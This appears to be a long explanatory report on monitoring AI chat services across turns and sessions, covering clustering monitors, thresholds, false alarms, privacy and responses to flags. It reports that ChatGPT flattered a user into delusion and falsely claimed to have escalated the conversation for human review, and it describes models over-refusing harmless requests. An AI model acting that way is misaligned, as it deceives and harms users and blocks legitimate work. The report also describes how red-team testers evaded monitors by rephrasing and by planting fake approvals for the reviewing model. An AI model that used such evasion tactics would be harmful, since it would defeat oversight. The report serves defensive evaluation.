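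The stateful monitor begins with the same ordinary monitor, the language model GPT-4.1 mini, which reads each request in its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. The software then converts the text into an embedding $e_t$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares the embedding with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of earlier requests and picks the closest:

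$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the closest cluster is not similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise, the request joins the closest cluster, and that cluster's centre moves slightly towards the request's embedding.

Each cluster keeps its suspicious texts in order of score, with duplicates removed. It qualifies for review when its $k$ highest scores add up to a set level and each of them is above a minimum:

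$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} \ge \tau_{\text{sum}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{(k)} \ge s_{\min}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score in the cluster, $s_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score 0.8 or more, and a cluster goes to review if it has four scores of at least 0.3 that total at least 1.6. If four accounts send related requests that each score 0.45, the ordinary monitor lets all four through, but the cluster goes to review because the scores total 1.8. A single request can also trigger a review if its score is just below the refusal threshold.

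In the review, a language model reads the current request and the most suspicious texts from the cluster, then allows or refuses the request. Its instructions are to treat matching steps in different sessions as strong evidence and repetition within one session as weaker evidence, and not to refuse merely because a text mentions software vulnerabilities, since defenders write about those too.

Clustering keeps the amount of computation manageable. If a million earlier conversations form 2,000 clusters, the software compares each new request with 2,000 clusters instead of a million conversations. The language model reviews only a small fraction of requests, so about 99% of all requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

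### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid the attack conversations among harmless transcripts of agents writing code and using the web. They used 50 attack tasks and drew a new set of harmless transcripts five times. Both monitors used the same model and safety instructions. They counted an attack as caught if at least one harmful request was refused, and any refusal in a harmless conversation as a false alarm.

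| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The researchers write that the stateful monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. Its lead in recall is 6 to 12 points with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one and about 11 points with 100, which doesn't clearly show narrowing, though the false-positive rates differ.

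Comparing results at roughly constant recall is more informative. To catch around 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor refuses 2% to 3% of harmless conversations in the lighter traffic and 4.30% in the heavier traffic. If both contain 272 harmful conversations, an example from the paper, the monitor refuses between 64 and 84 of 2,720 harmless conversations in the lighter traffic and about 1,170 of 27,200 in the heavier traffic.

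Clusters probably become less informative as harmless requests accumulate in them. Suppose each harmless request in a cluster has a 1% chance of looking mildly suspicious, and five suspicious-looking requests trigger a review. With 100 harmless requests, chance alone would trigger a review about 0.3% of the time. With 1,000, it would do so about 97% of the time. A builder can make the clusters narrower or delete old requests sooner, but either change makes it easier to miss a slow attack.

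Real services handle far more than 100 harmless conversations for each distributed attack. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table is about 29 times the share of all live traffic that Anthropic's finished exchange system refused. The harmless transcripts also came mostly from software engineering, customer service and web tasks, so they provide little evidence about false alarms for security professionals, whose legitimate requests would probably fall into the same clusters as an attacker's.

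Linking accounts also sped up the slowest detections. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the slowest detections came after 25.4 harmful steps with the stateful monitor, compared with 37.2 with the ordinary one. Part of this gain comes from catching more attacks, because the researchers gave each missed attack a detection time equal to its full length.

### Two months of attempts to get past the monitor

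Six testers then attacked successive versions of the stateful monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they could open new sessions and accounts whenever they liked. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs.

The testers found that they could scatter related work across neighbouring clusters, and so delay a review, by describing it in different words. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to several related clusters instead of one. The testers also found that ambiguous texts stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious texts.

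Some testers targeted the reviewing model by planting misleading text, such as fake approvals. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Any model that reads evidence from suspects is exposed to this attack, because the suspects can write some of that evidence for the model to read. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, but with so few sessions the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

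Most surprisingly, the monitor also flagged ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not designed it to catch. Testers developing a jailbreak tried many variants, often under new user IDs, and these variants fell into the same clusters. For both jailbreaks and distributed attacks, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose with length up to a few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

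That contrast depends partly on how the researchers built the monitor. They instructed its reviewing model to give less weight to repetition within a session, and a cluster qualifies for review mainly because of activity in other sessions. So the result doesn't show that a sequential monitor, designed to follow one conversation, would also stop improving at that length. The testers also left far more traces than an attacker who succeeds on the third attempt would. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

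### An inventory for each user

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, links conversations by user ID and records what the user has obtained. They argue that a stated purpose is easy to fake, while the model's output and the results of its tool calls are harder to disguise. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. The detector then turns every session into a row of ones and zeros, $v_t$, that marks which components the session produced, and adds it to the user's inventory with a logical "or":

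$$I_t = I_{t-1} \lor v_t$$

It flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components $R$ that some attack requires:

$$\frac{|I_t \cap R|}{|R|} \ge \theta$$

For the student whose exam rules forbid outside help, the inventory for an exam answer might have four items: sources, arguments, an opening and a conclusion. If the student gets three of them in three separate chats, the inventory is 75% complete. A hundred chats about football in between would lower an average taken across all the chats, but would not change that figure.

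Because the inventory never shrinks, false alarms about harmless users also become more likely every month. Anyone who practises essay writing for long enough will collect all four items. The detector can't recognise an attack that is missing from the experts' list. Because it follows a single user ID, it would also miss an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts, a case that Isak and Dressman leave to future research.

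### Carrying a warning to the next conversation

People at risk don't usually open new accounts to avoid a monitor, so a company can use simpler methods to link their conversations. The company still has to make the chat model respond well to the information it already has. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

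OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It published no measurements with this statement, so outsiders could not tell how many failures came from weakened safeguards and how many came from longer conversations giving the model more chances to fail. In August 2025, the company was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another.

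In May 2026, OpenAI announced a method in which a separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes safety summaries. These record facts from earlier conversations that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI says it does not use them for general memory or personalisation. Mental health specialists advised on when to write a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should take it into account. The company has not said how many days it keeps the summaries.

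In the medicines case, the model would have a note of Monday's message when it read Tuesday's question, so it could ask how the person is before discussing doses. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such notes, since a model can easily fail to use a relevant fact in its input.

The company reports these increases in safe replies on difficult test conversations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
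|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI tested its own system and didn't report starting rates. If a 50% improvement is relative, it could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and in the second case most replies would still be unsafe. The gains within one long conversation also reflect new policies and training, so they don't show that the summaries themselves helped.

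OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here, because a factual error in a summary can affect every conversation in which the model uses it. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries. That is a good sign for most people, but this comparison could easily miss a serious mistake that affects one user in a thousand.

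OpenAI has since announced further measures that rely on earlier chats. In a 30 October post summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it said ChatGPT would be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when recent chats contain signs of possible violence. OpenAI may also temporarily pause an account after several chats in which the user seems fixated on violence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

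### A million words without an intervention

In 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed it with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

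The tools were classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for studying emotional well-being. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with the user. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 90% of the messages affirmed that Brooks was unique.

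Adler ran these classifiers after the event. OpenAI had not committed to using them on live conversations, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The case therefore shows that the company had a way to detect the problem and that no intervention followed, but not that staff received a warning and ignored it. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

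It is also unclear how often the classifiers would mark ordinary conversations, since chat models often agree with people. But even a poor classifier, whose result for any single reply is weak evidence, can become informative when a monitor counts its results over time. Suppose it marks 30% of replies in normal use. In 200 replies it would mark about 60, and if the replies were independent, the count would rarely exceed 80. For Brooks, the count was above 170 out of 200. Replies within one conversation resemble each other, so normal counts would vary more than this, but a gap that large would still deserve attention.

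The human safeguards did no better. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team several times about the psychological harm he had suffered. The team replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and why users should treat its answers critically. ChatGPT had told him that it had sent the conversation for urgent human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges were with an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

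### The privacy cost

Every method of linking conversations requires a company to keep something that it could otherwise delete or leave unread.

| Design | What it keeps | Who could suffer from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' clusters | Embeddings, scores and suspicious excerpts from many accounts | People whose requests resemble an attacker's |
| Isak and Dressman's inventory | A list of components that each user has obtained | People whose ordinary work involves the same components |
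| OpenAI's safety summaries | Short notes about a user's earlier warning signs | People whose remarks the notes misreport |

Users have limited control over whether safety features use their earlier conversations. Turning off memory and personalisation does not turn off these features, according to OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may also keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to view, correct and delete ordinary memories, but gives no such instructions for safety notes.

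There is a reasonable case for denying users an opt-out. Attackers would be the first to opt out, and a person in crisis might do so just when the feature could help. A short note also reveals less than a full transcript, which the company usually stores in the user's chat history anyway. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. They see a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, which can help clear someone whom an automated check has wrongly flagged.

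A note reading "possible suicidal intent" may be the most sensitive sentence in an account, and even if it was written to protect the user, it can be put to other uses. Courts can demand stored data, though a company can't produce a note that it never wrote or has already deleted. In a dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI said it was holding some user data from April to September 2025 solely to meet legal obligations, though it had not handed the data over and was contesting the newspaper's demands.

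Police referrals raise the stakes further. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer imminent threats to others. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but gives no breakdown. A Futurism article recognises the privacy concerns but criticises the company for revealing little about how its system works. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the balance between privacy and safety is right without knowing how many referrals were mistaken.

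People may also write less freely if they know that a remark will be linked to their other conversations and accounts. This would harm users and make the check less effective, because the check depends on people disclosing their distress.

Even rare mistakes matter when a check covers hundreds of millions of users. According to the internet ethicist Irina Raicu, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. She also cites a figure of 800 million weekly users, which would make that about 560,000 people a week. If a check wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the other users, or about 800,000 people, most of the sensitive notes would be about people who showed no such signs.

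How long a company keeps its notes affects both privacy and accuracy. Suppose a system writes a mistaken note after one conversation in 10,000, and each user has one conversation a day. If notes last 30 days, about 0.3% of users have a mistaken note at any given time. If they last a year, the share rises to about 3.6%. Keeping notes longer also lets the system catch risks that develop more slowly, so a builder needs to know how quickly real cases unfold before choosing how long to keep them. OpenAI has not published how long it keeps its summaries or how often they are wrong.

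## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens after a flag

If a safety check produces a score, its builder has to choose the threshold for a flag and the response to it, and these choices depend on each other. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a hundred may be acceptable if the assistant only asks a question, but not if the company closes the user's account.

### A million conversations, a hundred of them harmful

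Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its check has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The check catches 94 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,065 is correct. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be correct, $F$ can't be much higher than $\pi R$, which here is 0.0094%.

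At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the check would flag 100 harmless conversations. If it still caught 94 harmful ones, nearly half its flags would be correct, but a stricter threshold misses more attacks. In the last two columns below, harmful and harmless scores are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that recall is 94% at a 10% false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless flagged | Correct flags if recall stays at 94% | Harmful caught on the bell curves | Correct flags on the bell curves |
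|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,065 | 94 | 1 in 1,065 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 107 | 70 | 1 in 144 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 40 | 1 in 26 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 19 | 1 in 6 |

The AUC on these curves is about 0.98 in every row, so it can't tell a builder whether any single threshold is good enough.

Tests of real detectors show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors that look for agents obeying planted instructions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 would catch 77% of them but raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Another detector, with an AUC of 0.936, would raise only 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about a quarter of them correct, but would catch 68% of attacks.

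Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The first of these detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those chosen to resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A builder whose users include many security professionals should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

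Some tests that try to reflect how rare harm is still overstate its frequency, which makes accurate flagging easier. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, 800 times the rate in the million conversations above. Even at that rate, no model it tested both caught at least 75% of the harmful cases and got at least 70% of its flags right.

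A probe with a higher AUC can be a worse alarm at a given threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes an exploratory change to a probe's training that lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

### False alarms add up over a conversation

If a monitor has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm at each turn of a harmless conversation, and turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is

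$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 39% in a 50-turn conversation and 2% in a two-turn conversation. If a service had equal numbers of both, about 95% of the harmless conversations it flagged would be long ones, so false alarms would mainly affect the people who use the service most.

Turns in the same conversation are not really independent. As Gao points out, without assuming independence, the rate for the conversation can be anywhere between $p$ and $np$, here between 1% and 50%. It is near 1% if the same few conversations trigger nearly all the alarms, and near 50% if each alarm occurs in a different conversation. The builder can't find the rate by collecting more data on single turns, and has to count how many whole conversations trigger an alarm.

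To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of conversations of length $n$, the rate per turn would have to be

$$p = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

A 1% limit per conversation allows 0.5% per turn in a two-turn conversation and 0.02% per turn in a 50-turn one. A single threshold will therefore be too strict for short conversations or too loose for long ones. This is the basic reason to vary the threshold with length.

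A live monitor can keep the total false-alarm rate for a conversation below a fixed limit $\alpha$, even when the conversation's length isn't known in advance. One way is to set the false-alarm rate at turn $t$ to $\alpha/(t(t+1))$, which works even if errors on different turns are related. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the rate is 0.5% on the first turn and about 0.009% on the tenth. This makes the monitor least sensitive late in the conversation, when a gradual attack is likely to reach its goal. A builder worried about such attacks could set lower rates for early turns and higher rates for later ones.

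Length can also change the scores. Sheta and colleagues recommend length-aware thresholds partly because harmless messages dilute the signal when their detector scores a whole history at once. Such a detector might need a lower threshold for long conversations, while one that keeps the highest score from any turn needs a higher threshold. The safest way to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold is to plot the scores of real harmless conversations by length.

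### Setting the threshold on real conversations

Thresholds often fail on new data. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports a threshold that worked on synthetic chats but flagged most real ones. When Sheta and colleagues applied the same threshold to a different chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged between 38.8% and 82.9% of harmless conversations, depending on how many messages the detector scored together.

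Less obvious changes can also shift a detector's false-positive rate. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that one detector, with its threshold set to catch 90% of attacks in the paper's own benchmark, flagged 11.6% of about 1,000 harmless conversations from a public collection. With the threshold set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark, it flagged 20.0%. Abbasi and colleagues found that hiding the names of an agent's tools raised one detector's false-positive rate from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold. A service that adds many new tools may therefore need to set its threshold again.

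To set the threshold, a builder needs harmless conversations from the service itself, kept separate from those used to train or test the check. For each conversation, the builder records the highest score the check gives at any turn, since that score decides whether the conversation would be flagged. The builder uses these scores to set the threshold, then measures the false-positive rate once on the test conversations. If the builder keeps adjusting the threshold to improve the test result, the test no longer shows how well the check will work on new conversations.

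There is a minimum useful sample size. Suppose the builder sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless conversations. If more than a share $\alpha$ of all harmless conversations would score higher, the chance that none of the $m$ did is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

| False-positive rate to guarantee | Harmless conversations needed, with 95% confidence |
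|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

With only these minimum numbers of conversations, the builder has to use the highest score in the sample as the threshold. The conversations also have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for one set of browser tasks, too few even for a 10% limit. The procedure therefore set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which could be mistaken for a false-positive rate of zero.

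Even a large enough sample doesn't guarantee that a threshold will hold on different traffic. On another of Gao's benchmarks, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. At a threshold meant to allow 5%, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 on that benchmark caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed a planted instruction. Gao treated up to ten attempts at a task as one case, and one high score among the harmless attempts was enough to count as a false alarm. This probably pushed the threshold above the scores of the real attacks.

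Real traffic contains some attacks that nobody has labelled. If one is in the sample, it may well have the highest score and set the threshold far too high, so someone should read the highest-scoring conversations before fixing the threshold. An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for one group. In Gao's tests, one monitor wrongly flagged 2 of 75 cases, and both were among the 14 that used the workplace chat program Slack. Two cases prove little, but they show why a builder should check false alarms by topic and by type of user.

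### Choosing a response

A flag justifies a response if the harm it would prevent outweighs the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ now be the chance that a flagged conversation is harmful, $B$ the benefit of responding if it is, and $C$ the cost to the user if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the benefit of refusing a harmful request is 99 times as large as the damage from wrongly refusing a harmless one, the company should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If suspending an account brings the same benefit but does a harmless user 50 times as much damage as a refusal, the company should suspend only when the chance of harm is above about 34%.

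In the opening example, about one flag in 1,065 was correct. Refusing every flagged conversation would make sense only if stopping one harmful conversation justified about 1,064 wrongful refusals. That might be true for biological weapons, but it isn't for insulting poems.

The score is usually a poor estimate of $p$. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations gives a new conversation a 95% probability of harm. On a service where 100 in a million conversations are harmful, the actual probability is about 0.2%. Builders can estimate $p$ properly by having people review a random sample of flags at each score level.

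| Response | Cost to a harmless user | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | An extra message | The request is ambiguous and the answer could change what is safe to say |
| Give a limited answer | Some missing detail | Part of the answer is safe whoever is asking |
| Pass the request to a weaker model | A less capable answer | The harm depends on the stronger model's abilities |
| Refuse | No answer | Harm is likely, or severe enough to justify many mistakes |
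| Send it for human review | Some loss of privacy, and perhaps a delay | The possible harm is severe, the evidence is unclear and flags are few |
| Restrict or close the account | Loss of the service | Strong evidence, preferably from several conversations, points to serious misuse |

A builder can use several responses with the same check, such as asking the user a question at a moderate score and refusing at a high one. In a cascade, the mildest response is to send the exchange to a better classifier, so Anthropic's probe could escalate about 5.5% of traffic without inconveniencing all the users involved.

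In the medicines case, the assistant can ask how the person is and give a limited answer that leaves out details about dangerous amounts and points them towards support. If it instead refused every request on an alarming subject, it could end up like the *ShallowDefend* models that refused about half of one set of harmless requests.

Human review works only if the number of flags is small. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the 100,084 flags in the opening example would take about 8,300 hours, while reviewing the 119 in the last row of the bell-curve calculation would take about ten. Later review can't block a reply in time, but it can still identify people whose requests the model refused.

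### When the user explains a harmless purpose

Asking for clarification helps only if the assistant can use the answer. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested this with CarryOnBench, which pairs each of 398 harmful-looking requests with a harmless purpose. The purposes are based on contexts that people had checked for *CASE-Bench*. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course.

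The researchers ran 5,970 conversations with 14 models. The user followed up in various ways, such as explaining the purpose, asking again with that purpose in mind, complaining about the refusal or just saying "I see". Gemini 3 Flash wrote these messages according to a fixed plan. For each purpose, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information the user would need. They measured a model's usefulness as the share of that list it had supplied by the end of the conversation. GPT-5.2 separately rated every reply for harm on a five-point scale, with 4 or more counted as harmful.

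| Model | Useful, first reply | Useful, purpose in the first message | Useful, later turns without an explanation | Useful, later turns with one | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
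| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Models become useful again after the user explains their purpose. Across the 14 models, usefulness ranged from 10.5% to 37.6% in the first reply and from 37.0% to 75.2% after clarification. Thirteen did better after clarification than when the user stated the purpose at the start. The researchers conclude that a conversation can work better than giving the purpose at once, but the models also had several replies, rather than one, to cover the list. Comparing later turns with and without an explanation is fairer, and the explanation still made a large difference.

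The loss of safety varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more useful, while its share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by only 4.3 percentage points. For Qwen3-Next-80B, that share rose by 55.6 points. The user's explanation doesn't account for the whole increase, because more replies also mean more chances for a harmful one. On the five-point scale, the average score for Qwen's most harmful reply rose from 1.5 to 3.3 without an explanation and to 3.9 with one, so about three quarters of the increase occurred even when the user gave no reason.

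Explaining the purpose worked better than repeating the request. Replies that followed an explanation were 16.4 points more useful than the model's average and 0.32 points more harmful. When the user asked again in a way that showed the harmless purpose, replies were 14.9 points more useful but 0.84 points more harmful. Complaining or rephrasing made replies less useful without making them safer. An assistant that asks "What do you need this for?" therefore encourages the kind of follow-up that worked best.

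As with any unverified claim about who is asking, the user may be lying. An attacker can mention a marketing course as easily as a student can. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem in CarryOnBench by using purposes that people have confirmed as harmless, so every user in it is honest. This is reasonable for measuring over-refusal, but a model that believed everyone would also recover its usefulness very well.

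The assistant can still use the stated purpose to decide what to include. A marketing student needs to know what makes a celebrity's style distinctive and how parody accounts identify themselves, but not how to deceive the celebrity's followers. If the assistant gives only what the stated purpose requires, someone who lies about being a student gets only the marketing information. This works when the harmless part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part. When it can't, as with software that exploits a security flaw, the company needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a verified employer.

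### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

Anthropic used several of these responses together when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees the switch. Approved organisations could use the same underlying model, as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed.

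At launch, Fable's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said it had deliberately set them to be cautious and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests, but it didn't say how often. At exactly 5%, a million sessions would produce 50,000 flags, compared with 500 refusals per million exchanges in Anthropic's earlier system. The rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts exchanges, and Fable's classifiers cover many more subjects. A rate near 5% is tolerable only because the response to a flag is milder, so most people who trigger one still get a good answer.

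Sending a flagged request to a weaker model helps only if the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. This makes sense for requests to find software vulnerabilities, because Fable is much better at that than Opus. It wouldn't help with the paracetamol question, which almost any model can answer.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology and chemistry now go to Claude Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Neither answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a flag. The original request stays in the conversation, so switching back to Fable may trigger the same flag again, though editing the earlier message often helps.

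Users can report mistakes, and people doing defensive security work can apply for verification if Opus blocks them too. Letting people edit and retry helps harmless users, but it also helps attackers find wording that passes. Anthropic tries to discourage such probing by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It charges only in categories where it says false alarms are rarest, but a harmless user who is wrongly blocked in one of those categories still has to pay.

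Telling users about the switch matters because someone who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer can't correct any misunderstanding behind it, and may rely on work that is worse than it looks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also secretly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, and withdrew that policy after a backlash that began within hours of the launch. Some requests about developing AI models still trigger a switch, but users now see it.

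### Delaying the release

When no threshold catches enough attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate, the company can improve the check before it releases the model. Anthropic's chief executive described such a decision in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which the company had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

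This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still use the existing models, including Fable 5.2. Amodei's statement gives no required recall or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, blocked too many harmless users or both. It does show that a company can make release depend on how well a check works, and accept a commercial cost when the check falls short. This condition would be more convincing if the company published the standard in advance.

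### An acceptance checklist

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a check can ask the builder for the following.

1. A description of the harm, what counts as one case (a reply, a conversation or an account), and an estimate of how many cases per million are harmful.
2. Recall and the false-positive rate at the exact threshold the service will use, with the number of cases behind each.
3. The expected number of correct and false flags per day, and proof that reviewers can handle those sent to them.
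4. Evidence that the threshold came from real conversations on this service, that none of them appear in the test, and that there were enough to support the claimed rate.
5. False alarms broken down by conversation length, language, subject and type of user.
6. A reason for each response, based on how likely and how severe the harm is at that score.
7. Results from honest users who explain themselves and from attackers who give the same explanation.
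8. Results from testers who can see the response to a flag and try again.
9. A way for users to learn that a check has affected their answer and to challenge it.
10. A date for the next review, a list of changes that would require an earlier one, and the results that would stop the release.
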